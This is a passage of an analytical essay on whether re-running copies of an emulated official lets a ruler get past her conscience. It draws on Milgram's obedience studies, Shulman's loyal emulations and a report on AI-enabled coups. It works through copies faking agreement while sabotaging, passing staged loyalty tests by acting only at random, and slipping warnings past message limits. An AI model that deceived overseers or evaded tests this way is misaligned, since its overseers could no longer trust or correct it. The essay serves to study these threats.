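| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10 per cent |
| The teacher decides how strong the shocks should be | 1 of 40 | 2.5 per cent |

Each row describes different people, and the groups were small. In one version Milgram had the learner mention heart trouble, and 26 of 40 teachers obeyed. When he repeated it with different actors in the two main parts, 20 of 40 obeyed. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so a difference of 10 points between two rows is weak evidence of a real difference.

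The larger differences are much harder to dismiss. Haslam and colleagues found that eight features independently affected obedience, including whether the experimenter gave clear directions, how near the learner was, and whether other people refused. The minister could arrange most of these for the registrar. He could surround her with colleagues who approve of the purge, keep the voters' complaints away from her, and ask her only to check the spelling of the names while another clerk deletes them.

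If the people in two versions of Milgram's experiment were alike on average, the difference in obedience between the versions equals the average difference in each person's chance of obeying. Obedience was 40 points higher with the experimenter in the room than with him on the telephone. No one's chance of obeying can rise by more than 100 points, so at least 40 per cent of people must have been more likely to obey when he was present, allowing for sampling error. Milgram ran the versions one after another and didn't assign people to them at random, which weakens the assumption that the groups were alike. But the groups would have to be very different to explain a 40-point gap.

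Group comparisons can also hide effects. If a new wording made a fifth of people more willing to obey and another fifth less willing, the overall rate wouldn't change. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparisons between groups therefore can't accurately estimate how much wording affects moral judgements. They tested four kinds of wording effect on the same people. Changes that cancel out in an average still help the minister, since he only needs a wording that works on her.

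Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's settings had such different effects. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam (not Nick Haslam, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*) and Reicher argue that people do harm when they identify with an authority who presents it as virtuous, rather than obeying blindly. *Shock Treatment* (2015) supports this with historical work on Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann, who knew what they were doing and showed initiative. If this is right, the minister would do better to persuade the registrar that they are both protecting the election than to keep giving orders.

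*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) disputes the idea that obedience requires a shared noble cause. It cites research in which people obeyed as readily when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test as when they thought they were serving science. The minister can test both approaches on her, so the disagreement affects only which one he tries first.

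### What 65 per cent obedience means for one person

In the version of Milgram's experiment with the heart complaint, 65 per cent of the teachers obeyed. Perhaps each had a 65 per cent chance of obeying, so any of the 14 who refused might well have gone to 450 volts on another afternoon. Or perhaps 65 per cent of people would always obey in that setting and 35 per cent never would. Both explanations predict that repeating the experiment with new people would produce about 26 obedient teachers out of 40, with the same scatter around that number. As with the wartime rescuers, seeing each person decide once can't show which explanation is true, however many people take part.

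If everyone has a 65 per cent chance of obeying on each run, the minister needs about one and a half more runs on average to get a yes from someone who has just refused. If each person always obeys or always refuses in a given setting, he will never get a yes without changing it. Many intermediate cases are possible. If a quarter of people always refuse and each of the others obeys about 87 per cent of the time, the group rate is again 65 per cent. About 71 per cent of those who refuse once would then be people who always refuse, and the rest would probably obey on the next run.

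Running the same people twice would separate these cases. If everyone has a 65 per cent chance of obeying each time, about 45 per cent of people should switch between the two runs, and if obedience is fixed, nobody should. One run of each person gives only the average of *q*, a person's chance of obeying. Two runs also give the average of *q*<sup>2</sup>, three the average of *q*<sup>3</sup>, and so on, and with enough of these averages one could reconstruct how *q* varies from person to person. Counting the people who would never obey would take a great many runs of each person.

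Milgram could not repeat his experiment on the same person because it depended on deception. Once a participant in the role of teacher knew that the learner was an actor, they could not face the same choice again.

The points at which people stopped give indirect evidence of how much refusal depended on chance. Each teacher could be ordered to press up to thirty switches. If everyone had a chance of about 1.4 per cent of stopping at each switch, 65 per cent would still be going at the end, and the refusals would be spread fairly evenly. In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer combined eight of Milgram's conditions and found that people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. They weren't more likely to stop as his cries of pain grew worse. So refusal seems to have been a response to his withdrawal of consent rather than a lapse that could come at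 any time. But it's still possible that the learner's demand raised the odds of refusing and that luck decided who refused.

In Milgram's version with the heart complaint, 33 of the 40 teachers (82.5 per cent) went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 continued to the end. To repeat the experiment ethically, the psychologist Jerry Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts in a replication published in 2009 and counted those who were ready to go on. In his main condition this was 70 per cent, slightly below Milgram's figure. Milgram's result was evidently not peculiar to the early 1960s, but Burger tested new people, each only once, so his experiment doesn't show how much one person's decisions vary.

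### Criticism from the archives

Researchers who studied Milgram's papers and recordings have since found reason to doubt some of his numbers. Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, listened to the recordings and reported that the experimenter often went beyond his script and kept pressing people who had tried to stop. She also found that many participants had suspected the shocks weren't real. In 2020 Perry and colleagues published an analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed in the shocks stopped at a lower voltage on average than those who didn't.

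*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) describes the lesson people usually draw from Milgram's obedience experiments as one he constructed. According to the historical account it cites, Milgram adjusted the procedure until most people obeyed, and presented the programme as a theoretical discovery after journal editors had dismissed early versions as a mere demonstration. The paper still accepts that the studies have merit as demonstrations of how situations influence people.

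Two later studies partly answer the doubts about whether people in Milgram's experiments believed the shocks were real. In 1972 Charles Sheridan and Richard King told students to give real shocks to a puppy they could see, and 20 of the 26 gave the strongest shock available. Belief may also matter less than the criticism assumes. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) had people shock a computer-generated woman. The participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, but those who could see and hear her still tended to react, behaviourally and physically, as though she were real. Neither study shows what someone would do to a man they believed was dying.

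This criticism lowers the estimate of how many people would obey an order they fully believed was harmful. It also suggests that doubt makes obedience easier, so the registrar might be more likely to obey if the minister left her unsure whether the voters on the list are real. If the experimenter improvised, the obedience rates also include the effect of his adapting his arguments to each teacher, as the minister would, until some gave in.

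### Many orders to one person

In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar describes a method that uses repeated trials and doesn't deceive the volunteers. They come in pairs and take turns as agent and victim. On each trial the experimenter orders the agent to give the victim a real, mildly painful shock, and Caspar counts how many times each agent refuses. Some agents earn money for the shocks and some don't.

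Repeated trials give each person a rate of refusal, where Milgram got only a yes or no. An agent who gives the shock on 40 trials out of 60, for example, has shown that she can both obey and refuse. But the trials aren't repeats in the minister's sense, because the agent remembers the earlier ones. She may refuse now because she felt guilty a minute ago, or because she has decided to refuse every third order. Someone who refuses all 60 may have made one decision at the start and kept to it. The shocks are also mild, and the victim has agreed to them and will have a turn at giving them.

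*When the brain says "No!"* (2024), from the same line of research, reports brain scans of people resisting immoral orders. It leaves open whether people refuse mainly because they distance themselves from the authority or because they feel for the victim. The minister could exploit either motive, by making himself more agreeable or the voters less visible, but he would have to know which applied to her.

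### Why nobody has tested a true repeat

A true repeat would start the same person from the same state and give her the same order. Retests of living people differ from this in several ways, some of which raise the measured variation and some of which lower it.

Someone who answers the same question again a week later may have slept badly or just had an argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that such passing influences may explain the reversals they found, although they didn't test this. A registrar restored to eight o'clock has had the same night's sleep every time, so her answers should vary less than a living person's do from week to week.

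Memory can make people look steadier than they are, because those who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent. The researchers tried to prevent this by changing names, swapping the patients around and mixing the repeated questions in with dozens of others. These measures would not help with a grave order, because a person who had refused to ruin several thousand voters would remember it the next day.

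The closest natural case to re-running a mind is transient global amnesia, in which a person stops forming new memories for some hours and often repeats the same questions in nearly the same words. This hints that people may repeat themselves closely when they start from nearly the same state. But the patient's body and surroundings change over those hours, and nobody has given, or should give, such a patient an order she would think wrong.

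### The range the evidence allows

If the registrar were torn about a question, *q* could easily be between 10 and 50 per cent, and the minister would have her signature within an hour on thirty machines. The people who answered the hard kidney comparisons and the sacrificial dilemmas varied roughly that much without any pressure. But the registrar doesn't seem to have been torn, since on Monday she checked the names and found that every voter was lawful.

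The easy kidney comparisons are then the better guide. Fewer than one answer in 100 in them went against the usual choice, and some of those may have been slips that a registrar would correct before the purge was finished. Even with a *q* of 0.5 per cent, the minister would have a 95 per cent chance of getting a yes within about 600 runs. But a study of this size can't measure rates much lower than that. Even if all 900 answers to a comparison had agreed, they would only have shown that the rate was probably below about one in 300.

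There is no evidence below that level, where the minister could need anywhere from a few hours of computing to centuries of it. No experiment on living people comes close to distinguishing a *q* of one in 1,000 from one in a billion, and no research rules out a *q* of exactly zero for a person who understands the order. Monday's refusal also does little to narrow the range. By the usual standard of 5 per cent, a single refusal excludes only rates above 95 per cent.

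A change of setting could move her compliance rate out of this unmeasured region. Obedience in Milgram's groups ranged from 2.5 to 92.5 per cent, and the minister could try far more settings than Milgram did. Showing that her rate was below one in a million in even one setting would take millions of runs, which only a controller could make.

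## Whether the copy that obeys is of use to the controller

Suppose that after several hundred runs the minister finds a wording that gets the registrar to say yes. If he only needs the names taken off the roll, he may be finished within hours. But a purge creates more work, because voters will complain and a court may ask for the records, and the registrar handles both. The minister would therefore like to keep the copy who agreed, so he needs to know whether she meant it and whether she would agree to anything else.

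### Saving a trusted copy

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an employer could keep copied workers productive and loyal. The employer would save an emulation regularly and find the state in which it worked best, perhaps when it was rested and not yet bored. For each short job, the employer would start a copy from that state and delete it when the work was done. For a longer job, the employer could let one copy learn the background, save it, and divide the work among short-lived copies of the new state. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

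Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so what an employer learns about loyalty by testing some of them applies to the rest. He could give them exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations, and examine their software directly. Since experience might still change a copy's values, he would replace each one with a fresh copy after a short period of work. Shulman suggested that billions of copies of a single saved state could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force.

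Shulman has in mind copies that consent to deletion. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he says that self-concerned emulations in their place "would prefer to escape". For example, he suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

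The registrar has not agreed to any of this. If she learns that the minister will delete her at noon, she has a reason to stall, bargain or try to get word out. He therefore has to lie to her about the deletion, and every fresh copy has to believe the lie. An unwilling copy in a sealed machine may have no way of escaping, but he has to keep the machine sealed, and anyone who helps him has to be trustworthy. Shulman's employer starts with a loyal template and uses short runs to keep the copies loyal, whereas the minister started with someone who refused and searched for a moment when she gave in.

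The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, mainly to dispute the idea that such groups would grow until a few of them dominated the world. He argued that organisms, teams and firms share values more closely than species and nations do, and that finding and removing differences in values may be expensive. He added that even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly.

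Some of Hanson's objections also apply to a single registrar. If every copy starts from the same state and lasts only a short time, what the copies learn in different jobs is hard to combine, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that pushing minds further towards loyalty would weaken something else, such as mental agility, since genetic and cultural evolution have already made people fairly good members of loyal teams. The minister could lose that agility more directly. If the registrar signed because she was tired and not thinking hard about the list, every copy made from that snapshot will start out the same way, whereas Shulman's employer saves his worker at her best.

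Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains Shulman expected from shared values. Before being copied, an emulation could agree on what resources each copy would get and that a copy's life would end when it could no longer pay to live. A registrar might well accept such terms for lawful work. But they would not help the minister get an unlawful purge, and they would protect the registrar only if somebody could enforce them against the minister. Hanson accepted that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would agree on values more easily, so he and Shulman differ mostly about how far this would spread.

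### What a yes is worth

Refusing ends a registrar's run and achieves little, but agreeing gives her access to the roll. If she has guessed what the minister is doing, she may agree in order to sabotage the purge. She could strike the names but hide the original list where a court will find it, or record the deletions under a code that will make the next audit reverse them.

Nobody knows how often copies would obey or only pretend to, but suppose that 0.1 per cent of runs end in sincere obedience and 1 per cent in a false yes. In 100,000 runs, the minister would get about 100 sincere registrars and 1,000 saboteurs. He would wait about 91 runs on average for the first yes, which would have only about a 9 per cent chance of being sincere. Running more copies doesn't improve these odds, because each yes is equally likely to be false.

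The controller needs a way to tell sincere registrars from saboteurs. If 1,000 saboteurs and 100 sincere registrars say yes, a check that catches 90 per cent of saboteurs and never rejects a sincere registrar lets through 100 of each, so half of those who pass are sincere. If the check also wrongly rejects half of the sincere registrars, the figure falls to a third. Adding a second check as good as the original would raise the 50 per cent to 91, but only if the two checks fail independently, and a registrar who can fool one interviewer can probably fool another.

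The table keeps the rate of false yeses at 1 per cent and varies the rate of sincere ones.

| Runs ending in sincere obedience | Chance that a yes is sincere | After one 90 per cent check | After two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent | 50 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 50 per cent |
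| One in a million | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |

Doctors have the same difficulty when they screen healthy people for a rare disease and most positive results are false alarms. The more firmly the registrar opposes the purge, the less the minister can rely on her when she finally agrees. Even a registrar who would never carry it out might say yes, and then every yes would be false.

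The table may be unfair to him, though, because it uses the same rate of sabotage however conscientious she is. A conscientious person may also be unable to lie to a superior. A registrar as honest as Altshuler's butler, who couldn't lie to the constable, would refuse openly in nearly every run, and her rare yes would deserve more trust than a devious colleague's.

### Testing her on a false purge

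The minister can test a registrar more thoroughly than any employer can test a living official. He can save her state just after she agrees and run copies from that snapshot through a staged purge, with a dummy roll and an unguarded line to a journalist. If no copy betrays him in 300 staged runs, the chance of betrayal in a run from that snapshot is probably below 1 per cent, by the arithmetic he used for refusals.

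A saboteur would do badly if the staged runs looked exactly like the real purge. If she acts whenever she gets an opening, the staged runs expose her. If she waits until she is certain that the purge is real, she never acts. If she acts at random in one run out of 1,000, she will probably get through 300 tests undetected, but she will also let the real purge go ahead 999 times out of 1,000.

A check could catch far more than 90 per cent of saboteurs if the minister could stage everything the registrar encountered. He probably could for a single morning's work inside a sealed office. But she also deals with voters, judges and other officials, and he would have to imitate them convincingly for as long as her sabotage might take. He would also have to recognise sabotage, and a warning to a colleague might look like an ordinary courtesy at the end of a letter.

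Examining the software directly, as Shulman suggests, would avoid this, but finding a plan in the activity of billions of neurons would take much of the same understanding of the brain as editing the registrar. Elsewhere in his paper, Shulman describes teams of emulated inspectors who enforce treaties. Their messages would be public and kept short to prevent codes, and the teams would regularly return to a saved state. The minister could limit the registrar's messages in this way, but a registrar who can write only a few words is less useful to him.

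### Work he can inspect and work he can't

Her motives matter little if he can examine the result before anything depends on it. When he wants a signed document, he can run her in a sealed machine, read what she produces, and delete her. A valid signature serves him equally well whether she is sincere or hoping to sabotage him, and if the document is defective, he can just run her again. At the rates above he would need about 91 runs on average, compared with 1,000 to get a sincere registrar. To stop him, she would have to include a flaw that his lawyers would miss but a court would notice.

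Suppose the controller wants an emulated general to command troops during a crisis. He can't take his time checking her orders, because he needs her to decide faster and better than he could. If she betrays him, he can restore her, but not the troops or the city. Say that loyal service in the crisis is worth 1 to him and betrayal is worth minus 10. He breaks even only if the chance that she is sincere is 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. With a single 90 per cent check, the chance is 50 per cent and he loses 4.5 on average each time he relies on her. With two independent checks he roughly breaks even. Testing her in staged crises would help, but a real crisis may be unlike any he staged.

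Much official work lies between these cases. The minister could read every letter the registrar writes to a voter, but to check each one against the file he would have to do her job himself.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments show how easily someone can pretend to obey when nobody is watching. Milgram wrote in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, several participants gave weaker shocks than the procedure required and didn't tell him. Some assured him that they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch. Milgram thought they found this easier than openly defying him.

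These teachers disliked what they were doing and disliked confrontation, so they said yes and did something milder, without any plan to ruin the experiment. A registrar might similarly agree to the purge and then find reasons to keep most of the names, and she has more reason to pretend than a volunteer who could walk out. If this is common, false yeses may far outnumber sincere ones. The minister would notice at once if the names were still on the roll, but he might not notice if he had told her to discourage appeals and she was quietly telling voters how to win them.

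### Whether one yes leads to another

Suppose the registrar agreed sincerely, and the following week the minister wants another district purged. If she agreed only because of a chance fluctuation that has since passed, her probability of agreeing to the new order is still *q*. If *q* is 1 per cent, he needs about 100 runs on average for each new order. Saving her after every success means the runs needed for successive orders add up instead of multiplying, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for the next order.

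However, she will remember signing unless he restores her to an earlier state. She may regret it and refuse more firmly next time. Or she may tell herself that the purge was justified, and then another one will seem justified too. According to the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when they act against their attitudes and often relieve it by changing the attitude.

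A common test has people write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to decline, and simply tells the others to write. In theory, those reminded should change their attitudes more, since they can't blame the experimenter. One such study in 1983 had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants and found no significant difference between the two groups. But people who argued against their own view did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay. So the minister might gain something by having the registrar draft the official defence of the purge, even if he orders her to do it. However, the shift may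 come from thinking up arguments rather than from guilt, and writing an essay for a psychologist is very different from disenfranchising voters.

Salespeople and charities have long relied on a simpler idea, that someone who grants a small favour is more likely to grant a large one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, after the experiments that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. In one, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, to answer some questions about household soaps. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing the products they owned. Of these women, 52.8 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who had received no earlier call.

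In the other experiment, researchers asked people to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front yards. Fewer than 20 per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had been asked two weeks before to display a three-inch sign on the same subject.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that these percentages include people who had turned down the small request. About two-thirds of the women agreed to the soap questions, and none of those who refused later accepted the visit, so about four in five of the women who answered the questions must have accepted it. Comparing that figure with 22 per cent would exaggerate the effect, because the least cooperative women had already refused the soap questions. The minister could make the same mistake about a registrar who signed. She may agree more readily next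 time because signing changed her, or because whatever made her sign, such as a mood or a line of thought, hasn't passed.

Later studies have found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the experiments up to that time and got a correlation of 0.17 under the best conditions. If about half of the people asked agree overall, that is roughly the difference between 42 and 58 per cent agreeing. The technique worked only for prosocial requests, such as those for a good cause. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated Freedman and Fraser's study of household products. In 2003, asking a small favour first worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country.

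A rise from 42 to 58 per cent about doubles the odds of agreement. Nobody has tested whether the odds would also double for a registrar with a *q* of 1 per cent. If they did, her *q* would rise to about 2 per cent, and the minister would need about 150 runs instead of 299 for a 95 per cent chance of another yes. He would save some computing time, but the registrar would still nearly always refuse.

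But all of these were requests for help, and the minister wants to know whether one wrong act leads to another. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 132 results from experiments, with 14,443 participants, in which people first did, remembered or imagined something wrong. It found no reliable evidence that this made them more likely to do wrong again. They did become somewhat more likely to do something good, such as giving to charity, as if to make up for it. By that pattern, a registrar who had signed might go out of her way to help the next voter who complained.

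The evidence is thin, though. Only 18 of the 132 results came from studies that gave people a later chance to do wrong, and those studies typically had about 70 participants. Ferguson and colleagues also think the effects they found are inflated because unpublished studies are missing. The wrongs were minor, and participants faced none of the pressure to continue that Milgram's teachers did.

The minister can test whether the copy that signed is more likely to obey again by sending the next order to 1,000 copies saved just after the signature and 1,000 copies saved at eight o'clock. If more of the first group obey, he has gained a more compliant registrar, whether signing changed her or only showed that she was already in a mood to obey.

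### An hour's work and a year's service

Shulman's method works best for jobs that end before a copy can reconsider. The minister can start a copy of the emulated woman from the moment after she agreed, have the copy sign a second list, and delete her within the hour, before she hears voters complain or has a sleepless night.

If he keeps her on for longer, she has time to reconsider. She may meet people who couldn't vote, or read that a court has thrown out a similar purge. If there is a 1 per cent chance each working day that she changes her mind and acts on it, she has an 81 per cent chance of still obeying after a month of 21 working days, but only an 8 per cent chance after a year of 250. The daily chance might fall as she got used to the work and came to defend it, or rise as she saw more of the consequences. Laboratory experiments that last an hour can't show which would happen.

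Whenever she rebels, the minister can restore her to a day when she was still willing, provided he finds out in time. But she then loses everything she has learned since, including dealings that other people still remember. A judge who questioned her on Tuesday would find on Thursday that she didn't remember him. The minister could brief each new copy on what she had missed, but he would have to explain why she couldn't remember it and include the complaints that turned the last copy against him.

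## What repeated runs do to conscience as a check on power

If a minister deletes an emulated registrar an hour after she signs, she can do little of a registrar's ordinary work, but an hour is long enough to remove several thousand voters from the roll. Before he could re-run her, her refusal stood in the way of his order. How much the public loses when he can get past that refusal depends on how far rulers have ever needed the consent of people like her.

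### Rulers and the people they depend on

A ruler is no stronger in body or mind than anyone else, so his power has to come from other people. An extract on social power published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) describes this insight as so elementary that people often overlook it. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) builds a theory on it. He lists six sources of a ruler's power: the belief that he has a right to rule, the number of people who obey him, their skills, the habits and convictions that incline them to obey, money and property, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, including punishment, which police and soldiers have to inflict. The more closely a ruler wants to control a country, the more helpers he needs.

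Sharp thinks disobedience works only if it is widespread and people keep it up when the ruler punishes them. He also thinks they need organisations of their own, such as unions, churches or town councils, because a ruler can deal "one by one" with subjects who have none. The registrar's copies are about as isolated as anyone could be, since three hundred of them may refuse for the same reason without any of them ever learning that another did.

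In their 2008 study *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth tested part of this theory on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Among the nonviolent campaigns, the ratio of successes to failures was about 46 times higher when the security forces defected, after allowing for factors such as how democratic the country was. If half the campaigns without defections succeeded, about 98 per cent of those with defections would succeed. Defections had no significant effect on the success of violent campaigns.

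The figure of 46 comes from only 94 campaigns, and Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design can't establish cause and effect. Soldiers may change sides because they can see that the regime is about to fall. Only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns had defections. The data leave out movements that the authorities crushed early, which probably makes success look more common than it was. The study counts only large breakdowns in the execution of orders, so it leaves out the single soldier who won't fire, and it doesn't cover clerks or judges at all. It therefore supports Sharp on what happens when an army stops obeying, but gives little evidence about what happens when one registrar does.

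Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers today. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this dependence. Once AI systems could do those jobs better than people, a head of state might replace the people with systems loyal only to him, and human reluctance to follow illegal orders would no longer restrain him. He wouldn't have to replace everybody, since a small force can be enough if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. The report notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

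The systems in that argument obey because somebody built them to. The registrar still acts on her conscience in nearly every run, so her case shows how the check could fail even if nobody made officials more loyal.

### Twenty officials

Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through twenty officials, any of whom can stop it, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. Together, the officials stop the order about seven times in eight, even though each one is very likely to obey.

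Now suppose the controller can restore any official who refuses and try up to twice more. The chance that an official refuses three times running is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in 1,000. Each official therefore has a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying at least once, and the order has a 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 98 per cent, chance of passing.

More conscientious officials would make him work harder, but not by much compared with how safe they would have made the public before.

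| Chance that each official obeys | Chance that the order passes with one try each | Tries at each official for a 98 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent | 3 |
| 50 per cent | about one in a million | 10 |
| 10 per cent | one in 10<sup>20</sup> | 66 |
| 1 per cent | one in 10<sup>40</sup> | 687 |

Adding officials helps even less. If 200 officials were each 90 per cent likely to obey, a controller with one try at each would get the order through less than once in a billion attempts. With four tries at each instead of three, his chance would return to 98 per cent.

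Officials who never vary can produce the same 12 per cent. If one person in ten always refuses and everyone else always obeys, the chance that twenty people picked at random include no refuser is again 0.9<sup>20</sup>. Someone watching a single order couldn't tell this government from the other one, but here re-running the officials leaves the chance at 12 per cent, however often the controller does it. In a mixed case, where one person in 100 always refuses and the rest obey 90 per cent of the time, the order passes about 10 per cent of the time with one try each, and no number of tries can raise that above 82 per cent. The experiments on repeated choices leave it uncertain whether anyone always refuses.

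A controller can replace an emulation that refuses on every run with an emulation of someone else. If nine people in ten would always obey, he will have to try about 22 people on average to fill the twenty posts. He would need the same number of runs on average if every official obeyed 90 per cent of the time. Emulations that always refuse therefore protect the public only as long as replacing them is slow, expensive or visible.

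### What the model leaves out

Real officials watch each other, so one refusal may lead to others. In Milgram's experiments, far fewer participants gave the maximum shock when two fellow teachers refused to go on. If the third official in the chain refuses, restoring that official before the others hear about it keeps the refusal from spreading, so the model understates what the controller gains.

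It also treats the officials as twenty separate minds. Shulman imagined staffing a whole bureaucracy or police force with copies of a single saved state. A controller who did this would only need to find one saved state and one wording that almost always produced obedience. He could then put a copy at each of the twenty desks, and the twenty signatures on the order would reflect a single decision.

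A bigger omission is that a ruler who expects refusals may never give the order. Suppose he gains 1 if the order is carried out and loses 1 if somebody blocks it, because failure could lead to impeachment or prison. He will give it only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent, so he keeps quiet at 12 per cent and goes ahead at 98 per cent. Much of the effect of conscience may have come from deterring such orders, which historians cannot count because nobody gave them.

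Forethought's report on coups points out that plotters today have to work out which people would join them, and that someone who could reliably assess beforehand which AI systems would support a coup would take much less risk in staging one. The minister can find out which of his officials would obey by running copies of them in private, where a refusal does him no harm. Officials who refuse in every run can't stop him, because he learns who they are and can remove them before he sends the real order.

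The same equipment could also make officials more faithful to their principles. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers how an institution could keep to its founding values for a very long time. In a difficult case, it could start a fully reset AI system or brain emulation, or start several copies, inform them in different ways and let them discuss the answer. It could also cancel out random changes by taking a majority vote among many systems. Suppose a registrar would sign in 10 per cent of runs. If the law took the majority answer from 101 runs, she would practically always refuse. If the minister could keep any run that signs, he would get a signature from the same 101 runs more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

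Majority voting wouldn't restore the check on the government with twenty wavering officials, though. Each official obeys 90 per cent of the time, so a majority of each one's runs would nearly always favour obeying, and the order would pass almost every time. Occasional refusals had protected the public in that country, and majority voting discards them just as it discards occasional signatures.

### What a refusal does besides blocking the order

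The registrar's refusal on Monday kept the names on the roll, but its other effects might have mattered more. It delayed the minister shortly before an election. If she could reach anyone outside, she could warn voters and other officials. She could also testify about the order in court later. And because people knew her as an honest official, her refusal was evidence that something was wrong with the order.

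When an emulated person refuses an order, her refusal causes hardly any delay. Whoever gave the order can restore her to an earlier snapshot in minutes, or start a hundred copies at once and not wait for the first refusal. Her warning to others survives only if she sent it before he restored her, and she can't send one from a sealed system.

Re-running an emulated mind can also remove a witness to its refusal. If a registrar refuses a minister's purge and is re-run from an earlier state until she signs, the version who signs won't remember refusing. She can tell a court under oath that she never objected, and believe it. Unless somebody has kept records of the earlier runs, her honest testimony helps the minister.

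Her refusal is still evidence, but only the minister has it. He knows that a careful official examined the list and found lawful voters on it. Hearing the same person object 300 times on the same grounds might persuade him, but he set up the runs to get round her objections, so he probably isn't open to persuasion.

Witnesses can matter even when everybody obeys. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded the massacre, Western journalists described it, and outrage spread abroad within days. Stephan and Chenoweth call it the major turning point for the independence movement, which won a referendum eight years later. This depended on people who were there and remembered what happened, not on any soldier refusing to fire.

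### Asking one official after another

Rulers have always been able to ask somebody else when an official refuses an order, though this is slower than re-running an emulation. If twenty officials are each only 10 per cent likely to agree, the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent. Re-running one emulated official twenty times gives the same odds, but the living officials who refuse are still there afterwards.

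On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in and its cover-up. Cox had insisted on obtaining recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for extraordinary improprieties, so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. Solicitor General Robert Bork, the next in line, had made no such promise and believed that the president had the authority to give the order. He dismissed Cox that evening. Bork later said that he had meant to resign too, but that Richardson had urged him to stay so that the department would still have a leader.

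Newspapers soon called it the Saturday Night Massacre, and Forethought uses it as an example of officials refusing orders they regard as unethical. The two refusals held up the order for only a few hours, but the publicity lasted much longer. Telegrams of protest poured into Congress, where members introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. Three days after the dismissals, his lawyer told the court that Nixon would hand over the recordings Cox had sought. Within two weeks the administration had appointed another special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, whose demand for more recordings went to the Supreme Court, which ruled against Nixon in July 1974. He resigned in August.

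Cox's dismissal would have been news anyway, since he had defended his position at a televised press conference that afternoon. Nobody can say how much of the reaction came from the resignations, but the public learned from them that two of Nixon's appointees would rather lose their jobs than carry out his order. If Nixon could have restored Richardson's mind to its state on Saturday morning and tried other approaches until he agreed, the public would have learned only that the attorney general had dismissed a prosecutor.

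In the more recent case, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, directed prosecutors in Manhattan on 10 February 2025 to drop federal corruption charges against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, in a way that would let the government bring them back. Adams had pleaded not guilty. Bove wrote that the prosecution was interfering with the mayor's re-election campaign and his ability to help enforce immigration law, and that the department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, refused. She wrote to the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help with immigration enforcement in exchange for dropping the charges. The lawyers and Bove denied any such bargain, and Bove accused her of insubordination.

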